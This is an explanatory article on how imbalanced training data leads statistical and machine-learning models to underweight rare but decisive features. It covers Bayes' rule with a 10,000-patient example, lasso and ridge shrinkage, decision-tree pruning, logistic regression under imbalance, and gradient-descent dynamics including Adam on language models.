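# Rare but Important Features in Imbalanced Training Data: How Frequent Patterns Come to Dominate Model Decisions

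## What is a rare but important feature, and how much should it count?

A rare but important feature appears in few cases in a data set but is strong evidence about the right answer when it does. Medicine has many, such as a microscopic finding that settles the diagnosis of an uncommon skin disease. *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (2018), a statistics paper, gives an example from ordinary text, the word "ghastly" in a hotel review. Very few TripAdvisor reviews contain it, and those that do leave no doubt about the guest's opinion. Computer models that learn from examples often give such features little weight, and can still get nearly all of their answers right.

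### Classifiers, loss and the numbers that describe a test

Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a case (an X-ray, a doctor's note, a row of laboratory values) and returns one of a fixed set of answers, or classes. A feature is any property of that input that can bear on the answer. To train a classifier, engineers collect cases whose right answers, or labels, they already know, and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers fit. They measure the fit with a loss function, which gives each answer a number that grows with how wrong the answer is. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the risk of a classifier as its expected loss over the whole population:

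risk = E[loss(Ŷ(X), Y)]

Here X is the input, Y is the right answer and Ŷ(X) is the model's answer. Nobody has data on the whole population, so training usually minimises the average loss over the training cases instead.

Each case counts once in that average, so a kind of case that makes up 1% of the data supplies 1% of the terms. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) makes this argument about medicine and derives a bound from it. If rare cases are a share π of the data, their pull on the parameters (the gradient) is at most π/(1 − π) times the pull of the common ones. For π = 1%, that is 1/99. The bound holds only if a rare case pulls no harder than a common one, and a case that the model gets badly wrong usually does pull harder, so the bound is a rough guide at best. The paper's clinical example shows why this matters, since common diabetic retinopathy may respond to laser treatment, while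 rare retinal vasculitis needs drugs that suppress the immune system.

The same four numbers can describe a diagnostic test, a classifier or a single feature. For a diagnostic test, prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in someone who has it, and specificity is the probability of a negative result in someone who does not. The positive predictive value is the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease, and it depends heavily on prevalence. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat a demonstration by Germany's public health institute, which used a rapid Covid test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. A positive result is right 2.0% of the time if 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, and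 81.6% of the time if 1,000 in 10,000 have it.

### Rare classes, rare subtypes and rare features

Much of the research on rarity concerns rare classes, which are labels that few training examples have. *Mining with Rarity* (Weiss, 2004) gives the example of a set of 937 satellite images, of which 41 show oil slicks. It distinguishes rare classes from rare cases, which are small, distinct groups within a class, usually without labels of their own. Examples are a rare form of cancer within the class "cancer" and, from Weiss's companion chapter *Mining with Rare Cases*, flightless birds within the class "bird". Because "case" can also mean a single patient or image, "rare subtype" is a less ambiguous name.

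Weiss explains the difference with a drawing of an artificial data set, in which every point on the page is a possible input. The rare class, A, occupies five separate regions. A1 is fairly large, and A2 to A5 are small. The common class, B, fills nearly everything else (B1) and also has one small pocket (B2). The learned classifier misses A2 completely. It covers A3, A4 and A5 with narrow rules that each rest on very few examples, which Weiss calls small disjuncts. B2 shows that a common class can also contain rare subtypes, which collecting more examples of A would not help the classifier learn.

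Weiss argues that rare classes and rare subtypes are very similar and mostly respond to the same remedies. He also points out that they differ greatly in practice, because anyone can count a rare class from the labels, but outside artificial data nobody knows beforehand where the rare subtypes are. Researchers in medical imaging call it hidden stratification when a model does much worse on such unlabelled subtypes than its overall score suggests.

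A rare feature is a property of the input that few training cases have, whatever their class. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rare features from rare outcomes, which statisticians have studied for longer. The categories overlap, since a rare feature may mark a rare subtype, but it may also appear in every class. Some rare features may be useless. A feature's importance depends on its predictivity, which is how well the feature alone indicates the right answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictivity from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. An object that fills half of a photograph is more available than one that covers a few pixels, even if the smaller object is the better predictor.

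One well-known framework comes close to this subject but leaves it out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the probability of a label y, given an input x, into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(attributes | y, core) / P(attributes | core)] × P(y)

A rare class distorts the last factor. Attributes, such as the background of a photograph or a patient's demographic group, distort the middle factor when some of them are scarce or happen to correlate with a label. A decisive clue belongs to the core features in the first factor. Yang and colleagues don't consider changes in that factor because they assume it stays the same between training and use. Results about under-represented groups of patients therefore don't automatically carry over to under-represented signs of disease.

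Rarity can be relative or absolute, and both kinds cause trouble. Weiss's chapter describes a subtype that covers three training examples, 1% of the data. If the data set grows a hundredfold, the subtype covers 300 examples and is no longer rare in absolute terms, but it is still 1% of the data. The precision of a feature's estimated weight depends on the absolute count. Dong and colleagues prove, for a family of models that includes logistic regression, that the error in a rare feature's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Nρ), where N is the number of cases and ρ the feature's prevalence. Nρ is the expected number of carriers, the cases that have the feature. For estimating the weight, a million records with 60 carriers are therefore little better than 10,000 records with 60. Sampling can make things worse. If one record in a thousand has the feature and an analyst draws about 1,000 records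 at random from 100,000, at least 36% of such samples will contain no carriers.

A rare feature usually competes with a frequent pattern, which is a feature or combination of features that many training cases share. Many frequent patterns are valid signs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses the term shortcut when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the standard example, a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds relies on the background. That correlation exists in nature, but others arise only from how people collected the data, for instance if one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures. Medical models for pneumonia have similarly relied on hospital identifiers. Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on the task.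 If the task were to identify the bird's habitat, the background would be the right feature to use.

### An example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients with the same complaint. The cause is disease A in 9,900 of them and disease B in 100. (Here A is the common one, unlike in Weiss's drawing.) One finding, the clue, appears in 50 of the B patients and 10 of the A patients.

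| | Clue present | Clue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Disease B | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The probability of B is 1% before anyone checks for the clue. Of the 60 patients with the clue, 50 have B, so their probability of B is 83%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the odds of B before seeing the clue by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the clue occurs in B patients as in A patients. The clue occurs in 50% of B patients and about 0.1% of A patients, a ratio of 495. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 495 gives odds of 5 to 1. The clue's absence is much weaker evidence, lowering the probability of B from 1% to 0.5%.

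One classifier always answers A and is right about 9,900 patients, an accuracy of 99.0%. Another answers B whenever the clue is present and is right about 9,890 A patients and 50 B patients, an accuracy of 99.4%. The second classifier finds half of the B patients, while the first finds none. Yet on a test set of 1,000 patients, their scores would differ by about four correct answers, a gap that chance could easily hide. Using the clue barely raises accuracy because accuracy weights each disease by its number of patients, so here A counts 99 times as much as B.

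Using the clue can still lower the training loss. Engineers commonly train classifiers to minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives B a probability of 1% for everybody has an average log loss of 0.056. A model that gives B 83% when the clue is present and 0.5% when it is absent has an average log loss of 0.034, almost two fifths lower. So a model that reached the lowest possible average loss would use the clue. When a real model neglects such a clue, the cause is probably the small number of examples, the penalties that engineers add to keep models simple, or the course that training takes before it stops.

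### Bayes' rule as the standard

When the clue is present and nothing else distinguishes the patient, a model should put the probability of B near 83%. If its estimate is well below that, it gives the clue too little weight, and if well above, too much. Hermann and colleagues also measure shortcut use against an optimum. They define reliance as the extent to which a model bases its decisions on a feature, and bias as the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. Reliance alone would not show a fault, because some reliance on a less predictive feature can be optimal.

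Turning a probability into a decision also requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. To make the fewest errors, a classifier should answer B only if the likelihood ratio is at least the ratio of the base rates, here 99. The clue's likelihood ratio is 495, well above that threshold. If missing a case of B is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 9.9, and much weaker findings would justify the answer B. Weiss thinks unequal weights for the two mistakes are appropriate for most medical diagnosis, because a false alarm typically leads to further tests that expose the error, while a missed disease can kill. He also concedes that specific figures for these weights are rarely available.

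In *Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology*, Tomasini and Magnani (2025) give clinicians much the same advice without the algebra. They recommend preferring the more common disease when two explain a finding equally well, but keeping a rare disease on the list if missing it would be catastrophic. They also describe pathognomonic signs, findings that are enough for a diagnosis on their own, such as Henderson–Paterson bodies in the skin infection molluscum contagiosum. In Bayesian terms, such a sign has an infinite likelihood ratio, so no base rate can outweigh it. The clue in the example is not pathognomonic, because ten patients with A have it.

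A low base rate can outweigh a strong clue. If B affected one patient in 10,000 and the clue stayed as common within each disease as before, the probability of B given the clue would be under 5%. Anyone who still diagnosed B from the clue alone would be neglecting the base rate, as doctors often do. Hefter and colleagues gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly, depending on the problem. The physicians did not score significantly higher than the students on a measure combining correctness with confidence, though specialists and senior physicians scored higher than residents. An expert's sense that a sign is decisive is therefore useful, but it needs checking against counts before anyone uses it to conclude that a model neglects the sign.

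The 83% estimate is also uncertain. With 60 carriers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%. If the hospital had seen only 1,000 patients in the same proportions, five of six carriers would have B, and the interval would run from about 44% to 97%. With so little evidence, it is reasonable to move the estimate some way towards the base rate.

### Performance, representation and reliance

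When people say a model "misses" a rare feature, they may mean that it does badly on the rare cases, that it doesn't encode the feature internally, or that its output doesn't depend on the feature. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Performance is the easiest to measure but the least informative about how a classifier uses the clue. A classifier that uses the clue correctly still misses the 50 B patients who don't have it, so a sensitivity of 50% doesn't show that it underuses the clue. Another classifier might find 50 B patients without using the clue at all, for example because most of them came from one clinic whose name is on the form.

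To find out whether a network represents a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activity. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is available, not whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that what probes could read and what affected the answer differed in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity in the parts of the network that correspond to the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but replacing their activity no longer changed the answer.

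Reliance is how much the output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. One can test this by adding the clue to a patient's record that lacks it and changing nothing else. The original and edited records form a counterfactual pair. If they contain no other relevant information, the model's probability of B should rise from about 0.5% to about 83%. If it rises only to 2%, the model gives the clue too little weight, even if the model is 99% accurate and a probe can find the clue inside it.

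## Why do standard statistical models drop rare features?

Analysts often delete rare features before fitting a model, such as words that occur in very few documents or rare microbes in biological data. In *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, Yan and Bien call this practice wasteful. More than 90% of the 7,787 adjectives in their TripAdvisor data appear in fewer than 0.5% of the reviews, so a cut-off at that level would remove most of them. Even if the analyst keeps the rare features, the usual fitting procedures often give them little or no weight.

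### Few carriers, uncertain weights

Least squares, the simplest of these procedures, gives each feature a weight (its coefficient) and predicts the outcome by adding up the weights of the features a case has. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors on the training cases. For a feature that is either present or absent, and unrelated to the other features, the weight is the average outcome among cases with the feature minus the average among cases without it.

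Since the precision of that weight depends on the number of carriers, k, adding records without the feature barely helps. Yan and Bien prove a lower limit on the uncertainty that remains. If σ is the standard deviation of the random variation in the outcome, the probability that the estimated weight misses the true one by more than η is at least

2Φ(−η√k/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With four carriers, the estimate is off by more than half of σ at least 32% of the time, however many records there are. With 60 carriers, this lower bound falls to about 0.01%.

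A fixed k is somewhat artificial, because more records usually bring more carriers, but it does describe a hospital that adds records from a department where the sign never occurs. The theorem also concerns only the uncertainty in a rare feature's weight. It doesn't explain why models drop the feature, because least squares is as likely to overstate the weight as to understate it, so something else has to push the weight towards zero.

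### What penalties do to a rare feature

In models with many features, that something is usually a penalty on large weights, which analysts add so that the model doesn't fit the noise in the training data. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, and the lasso penalises their absolute values. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out what each penalty does to a binary feature that is uncorrelated with the others. If k of n cases have the feature, let m = k(1 − k/n), which for a rare feature is almost the same as k. Without random noise, and for a positive true weight, the results are:

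ridge estimate = true weight × m/(m + γ)

lasso estimate = true weight − λn/m, or zero if that is negative

Here γ and λ set the strength of the penalties. Rarity matters because the penalty on a weight is the same whether it improves the predictions for 60 cases or 5,000. The table shows the effect for n = 10,000, γ = 100 and λ = 0.01.

| | Feature in 60 cases | Feature in 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
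| Share of the true weight that ridge keeps | 37% | 96% |
| Size a weight must exceed for the lasso to keep it | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Ridge share after standardising | 99% | 99% |
| Lasso threshold after standardising | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 1.68 is impossible to reach if the outcome is a yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, because a single binary feature can't shift the average outcome by more than 1. The clue in the 10,000-patient example raises the probability of disease B by 83 percentage points, but this lasso would still give it zero weight, as would a logistic regression with the same penalty. The clue would get some weight only if λ were below about 0.005. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on cases left out of the fitting. That might well produce a small enough λ here, but the same λ applies to every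 feature, so the choice also depends on the other features.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of standardising, a common remedy that subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A rare feature has a small standard deviation, so the division enlarges its values. This removes the effect of rarity in ridge regression but not in the lasso, where the threshold for a rare feature becomes about λ√(n/k). Standardising lowers the rare feature's threshold from 42 times the common feature's to 6.5 times. Dividing by the variance instead would make the two thresholds equal.

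Standardising text and similar data, where most entries are zero, takes far more memory because subtracting the mean turns the zeros into other numbers. Larsson and Wallin list two common alternatives that keep the zeros, and both leave a column of zeros and ones unchanged. As a result, the data with the most rare features are often scaled in the way that penalises those features most. In one of their simulations, with 500 cases and 1,000 binary features, 20 features had a true weight of 1. The most imbalanced of the 20 took its less common value in 1% of cases, and without scaling the lasso consistently set its weight to zero.

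### How decision trees lose rare features

Decision trees have no weights to shrink, but they can still lose rare features. A tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a finding is present, until each case reaches a leaf, an end point with a class label. The program that builds the tree uses a score to choose each question. Weiss explains in *Mining with Rarity* that the usual scores measure how pure each branch is, meaning how far one class predominates in it, and weight each branch by its number of cases. A question that helps classify many cases slightly better can therefore score higher than one that classifies a few cases completely.

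In a dataset of 10,000 cases split evenly between two classes, a feature that occurs in only 60 cases, all of the same class, has an information gain (a standard score for choosing splits) of 0.0060 bits. A feature that occurs in half of all cases and points to the right class only 55% of the time scores 0.0072 bits, so a decision tree splits on that one first. The bias against rare features depends on how much of a class the feature marks. In the 10,000-patient example, the clue would score well because it identifies half of all the B patients.

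If a tree doesn't split on a rare feature at first, it becomes harder to use that feature later because each split divides the remaining data. Weiss calls this data fragmentation. After five rounds of even two-way splits on other features, there are 32 branches, and 60 cases with the rare feature average about two per branch. Many programs also set a minimum leaf size. If that minimum is five cases, a typical branch can no longer split on the feature. If a branch contains no training cases, most programs label it with the most common class.

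The last step is pruning, which removes branches whose apparent patterns could be due to chance. Any such test is hard for a small branch to pass. In *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) calculated that with two equally common classes, a rule needs at least seven training cases to be significant at the 99% level, so a valid sign that appears in only five cases would fail.

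### What happens to the small rules

Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is a rule, or disjunct. Holte and colleagues measured a disjunct's size by the number of training cases it classifies correctly. Small disjuncts are the closest a tree comes to recording rare subtypes, though some reflect only noise.

In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, which followed a 2000 study with Haym Hirsh, Weiss measured how concentrated errors were in these small rules across thirty data sets. One data set contains the votes of 435 members of the US Congress, and the tree-building program C4.5 had to predict each member's party from these votes. Without pruning, rules covering at most four training cases produced 5.1% of the correct test predictions and 73% of the errors. To compare data sets, Weiss defined an error concentration that is 0 if errors are spread evenly over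 large and small rules and 1 if the smallest rules make all of them. It averaged 0.47 for C4.5 and 0.45 for a second program, Ripper. For C4.5 it ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, so in some data sets errors were barely concentrated in small rules.

When Weiss increased the training data ninefold, C4.5's average error fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, but the error concentration, which measures how much of the error comes from rules that cover few examples, rose from 0.35 to 0.47. Rules that cover many examples became more accurate, and the extra data probably added new rare subtypes with only a few examples each.

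Pruning removed 38 of the 45 smallest rules from the tree for the Congress data and reduced its error from 6.9% to 5.3%. Over all thirty data sets, it lowered C4.5's average error from 18.4% to 17.5%. But the cases that the deleted rules covered then fall under larger rules, which become less reliable. When Weiss used only the largest rules in each tree, enough to cover half of the training cases, the pruned trees were wrong 12.9% of the time and the unpruned ones 11.4%. A doctor who acts only on a model's most confident predictions might do better with the unpruned tree, even though its overall error is higher.

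### Why noise hurts rare cases more

One reason for pruning is that a program often can't distinguish a genuine exception from a recording error. *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995) illustrates this with cases that consist of five yes-or-no attributes. Suppose the combination 11111 is 100 times as common as 01111 and belongs to the other class. If errors flip the first attribute 2% of the time, there are two corrupted copies of 11111 for every genuine 01111, so the wrong class has a two-to-one majority among cases recorded as 01111.

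Weiss tested this on artificial data in which the most common combinations were 16 times as frequent as the rarest. With 5% random errors in the attributes of both training and test cases, C4.5 misclassified 15.5% of cases with the most common combinations and 36.0% of those with the rarest. When only the training data contained attribute errors, the overall error rate was 6.3%. It was zero when all combinations were equally common, so the noise reduced accuracy through the rare combinations. When Weiss left one attribute out of the data, the error rate stayed at 0% for the more common combinations but reached 85% for the rarest, because pairs of combinations now looked the same and the tree predicted the class of the more common one.

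Wrong class labels did much less harm. Even when 30% of the training labels were wrong, the error rate for the rarest combinations was only 10%. However, each of these combinations still had about ten training examples, and the error rate would probably have been higher with fewer.

If hospital staff made attribute errors by ticking the clue's box for 1% of the patients with disease A in the 10,000-patient example, about 99 patients without the clue would be recorded as having it, in addition to the 60 who do. The probability of B given a ticked box would fall from 83% to about 31%. A model would then be right to give the box less weight, because the recording errors would have made it a weaker sign of B.

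### The case for ignoring rare features

Statisticians shrink and prune because most of the striking patterns in a handful of cases are coincidences. With two equally common classes, a useless feature with seven carriers has a 1 in 64 chance of occurring in only one class. Among 5,000 such features, about 78 would seem to predict the class perfectly. A model that relied on them all would make confident mistakes on new patients.

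The standard form of this argument is the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is a systematic error, such as the pull of a penalty towards zero, and variance is the scatter of an estimate from one sample to the next. For a rare feature with k carriers and true weight β, ridge regression keeps a share c = k/(k + γ) of the least-squares estimate, and its expected squared error is

c²σ²/k + (1 − c)²β²

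The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Suppose σ is 1 and a feature has four carriers and a modest true weight of 0.3. Least squares (c = 1) has an expected squared error of 0.25. Ridge regression with the best γ for this weight, about 11, reduces the error to 0.07. If most features are like this one, shrinking their weights is the right choice.

But γ is the same for all features, and a decisive sign has a larger true weight than most. With a true weight of 3 and the same four carriers, least squares still has an expected squared error of 0.25, while ridge regression with γ = 11 has one of about 4.9. The penalty improves the estimates for the many weak features, so shrinkage is defensible on average, but it makes the estimates much worse for features that are both rare and important.

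Weakening the penalty on all rare features is not a good answer either. Larsson and Wallin prove that as a feature becomes extremely rare, the chance that the lasso keeps it after standardising no longer depends on its true weight. Dividing by the variance instead makes the lasso almost always keep the feature, whether or not it matters. In both cases, the variance of the estimate grows without limit. They recommend tuning the scaling, and their simulations suggest that the best choice depends on how noisy the data are.

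With trees, too, neither extreme works well. Pruning lowers the average error a little, but Weiss reports that when Holte and colleagues eliminated all small disjuncts, overall error rose. Holte and colleagues also tried making these small rules more specific by adding every condition that each rule's training cases shared. The rules then made far fewer errors, but the cases that no longer fitted them fell under the large rules, and overall error stayed about the same.

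### Pooling related features

All of this assumes that the model must estimate each rare feature's effect from only the few examples that contain it. Yan and Bien propose pooling features that mean nearly the same thing. "Horrid" and "hideous" may each be too rare for their effects to be estimated, but a single feature that counts both, along with similar words, appears in more examples.

Researchers have proved how much grouping rare features can help the lasso in an extreme case, where every feature occurs in exactly one training case. The features fall into a few equal groups. All features in a group have the same true weight, which is zero for one group, and the true weights must lie within a certain range. As the data set grows, the probability that the lasso selects the right features with the right signs does not rise above 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the penalty, because there are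 so many useless features that some look stronger than useful ones by chance. If the lasso is instead applied to the totals of the correct groups, the probability approaches 100%, because the noise within each group averages out.

Nobody knows the correct groups in practice, so Yan and Bien arranged the adjectives from the TripAdvisor reviews in a hierarchy by similarity of meaning, using news and Wikipedia text and a list of positive and negative words. Their method then used the guests' ratings, from one to five stars, to decide which branches of the hierarchy to merge. They measured the mean squared error of its predicted ratings on 40,000 other reviews.

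| Method | 1,700 training reviews | 169,987 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling guided by the ratings | 0.870 | 0.729 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| Lasso without words in under 0.5% of reviews | 0.895 | 0.765 |
| Pooling until every feature is common enough | 0.971 | 0.956 |

With 1,700 reviews, the lasso performed no better than it would have with the rare words deleted beforehand. The rarest word it gave any weight was "filthy", which occurred in about eight reviews, while the pooling method gave weight to 797 words that each occurred in just one. With a hundred times as many reviews, the lasso almost matched the pooling method, and deleting the rare words clearly made results worse. The rare words had been informative all along, but the lasso needed more examples to use them.

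Even in the small sample, pooling reduced the error by only about 3% compared with the lasso, but the individual weights differed more. For complaints about noise, the lasso used only "heard" and "loud" and gave zero weight to "yelled", "shouted", "screaming", "crying", "blaring" and "banging". The pooling method gave each of those six a weight of −0.039, which seems sensible for a hotel review.

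Pooling can also hurt performance, as the last row of the table shows. That method used the same hierarchy but merged words only until they were frequent enough, ignoring the ratings. It did worse than the ordinary lasso at every sample size. In simulations, Yan and Bien also found that the advantage shrinks as the hierarchy less accurately reflects which features belong together.

Pooling works better for synonyms than for decisive medical signs. A sign that settles a diagnosis by itself may not be similar to any other feature, and if an analyst pools it with weaker findings, it gets their average weight. When experts already know that a sign is decisive, a more direct remedy is to penalise it less than the other features. Larsson and Wallin describe a form of penalised regression that allows a separate penalty for each feature. They base the penalties on the features' variances, but an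 analyst could also use separate penalties to exempt a sign that doctors have good reason to trust.

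## What does a shortage of one class do to training?

Penalties and pruning work against features that few cases have. Even if every feature is common, a shortage of cases with one label limits what a simple model can learn about that class and slows the training of larger models.

### How logistic regression averages a rare class

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted features as least squares does and then turns the total into a probability:

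P(rare class | x) = 1/(1 + e^−(α + β·x))

The intercept α sets the overall level, and the slopes β are the weights of the features. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept a fixed set of rare cases and let the number of common cases, N, grow without bound. The intercept then falls roughly as −log N, because the rare class becomes less and less likely. The slopes approach a finite limit, which is the β that solves

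x̄ = E₀[x e^(β·x)] / E₀[e^(β·x)]

Here x̄ is the average of the rare cases' features, and E₀ is an average over the common class. The right side is a weighted average of the common cases, and β sets the weights so that this average equals x̄. If the common class follows a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, the solution is β = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀). Both formulas depend on the rare cases only through their average.

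The theorem requires, first, that common cases surround x̄, meaning that some share of them lies beyond it in every direction, and, second, that extreme values be rare enough in the common class for the averages in the formula to be finite. In Owen's calculations, the slope shrank to zero with a Cauchy distribution, whose very heavy tails break the second condition. The first condition failed when all the common cases lay between 0 and 1 and the rare cases averaged 1.25, and the slope kept growing. A pathognomonic sign also breaks the first condition, because no common case has it. Without a penalty, its weight grows without limit, which is correct because its likelihood ratio is infinite.

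The limit can be a good approximation for real data. Owen used a set of 29,812 chemical compounds with six measurements each, of which 608 were active against a biological target. Replacing the 608 active compounds with a single point at their average hardly changed the slopes, and the scores from the models fitted before and after the replacement had a correlation of 0.9999.

A distinctive subtype inside the rare class therefore affects the model only by shifting the average. Suppose doctors take two independent measurements, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the common class. In 90% of rare cases the values are 2 and 0, and in the other 10%, a rare subtype, they are 0 and 4. A value of 4 is a nearly decisive sign, since only about 1 in 30,000 common cases exceeds it. But the average rare case is (1.8, 0.4), so the regression's slopes are 1.8 and 0.4. A patient with the rare subtype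 scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and about 19% of common cases score higher. A separate regression for the subtype would have slopes of 0 and 4, and only about 1 in 30,000 common cases would score higher than the patient. Owen recommends separate regressions when the rare cases form sharp clusters, but this requires finding the clusters first.

This averaging doesn't distort the weight of the clue in the 10,000-patient example. The average of a yes-or-no feature is its prevalence, so the clue's entry in x̄ is one half, the share of B patients who have it, and the limit formula gives the correct weight of 6.9. But the model loses information about how findings combine. *On the Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (2017) shows that, for yes-or-no features, correlations within the rare class don't affect the limit. If two findings each occur in 50 of the 100 B patients, their limiting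 weights are the same whether the same 50 patients have both or every B patient has exactly one.

*Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) extends the theorem to a wide range of other linear classifiers. Longer training can't undo the averaging, because the theorem describes a model that already fits the data as well as it can. More flexible models can avoid it. Owen notes that a decision tree would ordinarily change a lot if its rare cases were all replaced by their average. Neural networks can also represent separate subtypes, but they learn in small steps, and a shortage of one class affects the order in which they learn.

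### Why base rates come first

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. With log loss, each case adds (predicted probability − label) × feature value to the gradient for a feature's weight, where the label is 1 for the rare class and 0 for the common one. The intercept's feature value is always 1.

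A model of the 10,000 patients has only an intercept and a weight for the clue. Both start at zero, so the model initially gives every patient a 50% probability of disease B. The table shows the sum of all the patients' pulls at the start and once the model has reached the base rate.

| | Everybody at 50% | Everybody at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Net pull on the intercept | 4,900 downwards | 0 |
| Net pull on the clue's weight | 20 upwards | 49 upwards |

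At the start, the pull on the intercept is 245 times as strong as the pull on the clue's weight. The pull on the intercept disappears when the model's general estimate reaches 1%, because the small errors on the 9,900 A patients then exactly balance the large errors on the 100 B patients. With a learning rate of 1, the general estimate falls to 2% within about 70 steps. The estimate for patients with the clue then takes more than a thousand steps to rise to 50%, and continues toward 83%. After 200 steps, the model has learned how common the diseases are but almost nothing about the clue.

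Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied this phase in larger networks. The optimal constant solution is the best answer a model can give while ignoring its input, which for squared error is the average label. They analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps, so their learning can be written as a formula. Such a network learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs from strongest to weakest. They proved that, for data with a certain symmetry, the strongest pattern links the average input to the average output.

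Image-recognition networks behaved similarly in their experiments. Early in training, an output rose by about the same amount for every image, and only later did the network distinguish between images. Removing the intercepts from an image network did not prevent this, because the similarity between ordinary images has the same effect as intercepts. The uniform rise disappeared when the researchers placed each class of handwritten digits in a separate part of a larger image, which removed the overlap between classes. People who learned a similar task over three days, matching planets to plants, were also biased early on towards the most common answers, though the experiment could not establish why.

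### The initial drop in the rare class

Performance on the rare class can get worse before it improves. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, explain this by splitting the gradient into one part for each class. A small step reduces the loss of the rare class only if

1 + C cos(θ) > 0

where θ is the angle between the two parts and C is the length of the common class's part divided by that of the rare class's part. If the parts are equally long, the condition fails only when they point in exactly opposite directions. If there are 60 common cases for each rare one, C is about 60 at the start, and the condition fails as soon as the angle exceeds about 91°. A step that helps the common class then makes the model worse on the rare class.

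In an experiment with a 60:1 imbalance, recall rose to 100% for the common class within the first pass through the data and fell to zero for the rare class. After about 200 passes, the network was still not learning the rare class. The researchers also trained a network with each class's part of the gradient scaled to equal length. Its recall for the rare class did not drop at the start, and after 200 passes it had surpassed the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. This is good evidence that the unequal lengths caused the delay, since the data and the network were the same.

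In practice, training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of cases at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent. At 60:1, a batch of 61 contains one rare case on average, so the rare class's part of the gradient, already short, also varies in direction from batch to batch. Equalising the lengths no longer prevented the drop, but resampling to fill each batch with equal numbers from both classes did.

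Networks may also be slow to distinguish rare classes from each other. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) describes a network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. It first learned to recognise the common digits, then began to separate the rare digits from the common ones, and only later distinguished the two rare digits from each other. A hospital model trained on several rare diseases might learn to recognise that a case is unusual well before it learns to identify the disease.

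### Many rare classes at once

Slow early progress on a class that makes up 1% of the data barely affects the average loss. In a language model, however, every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is a class. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the kth most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Each rare word is a tiny class, but rare words together make up much of the text, so slow progress on them does affect the average loss.

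In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the words by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. The model made little or no progress on the rarest words when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but it made progress on all groups when trained with Adam, the usual optimiser (training procedure) for language models.

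They reproduced the gap with images. They started with the ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and putting a barcode in one corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. Each new class's barcode separates it from the original digits, so the barcode is also a decisive feature that very few images carry. Using all the data at every step did not help gradient descent, so the cause was not that small batches often miss rare classes.

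A simplified calculation shows why gradient descent is slow to learn rare classes. Suppose each class k has its own weight and a loss proportional to the square of that weight's error. If π_k is the class's frequency and a is the learning rate, each step multiplies the error by (1 − aπ_k). A learning rate much above 1/π₁ would make training unstable for the most frequent class, so the rate can't be raised enough to learn rare classes quickly. At a = 1/π₁, gradient descent learns the most frequent word in one step but takes about 6,900 steps to halve the error for the 10,000th most frequent word.

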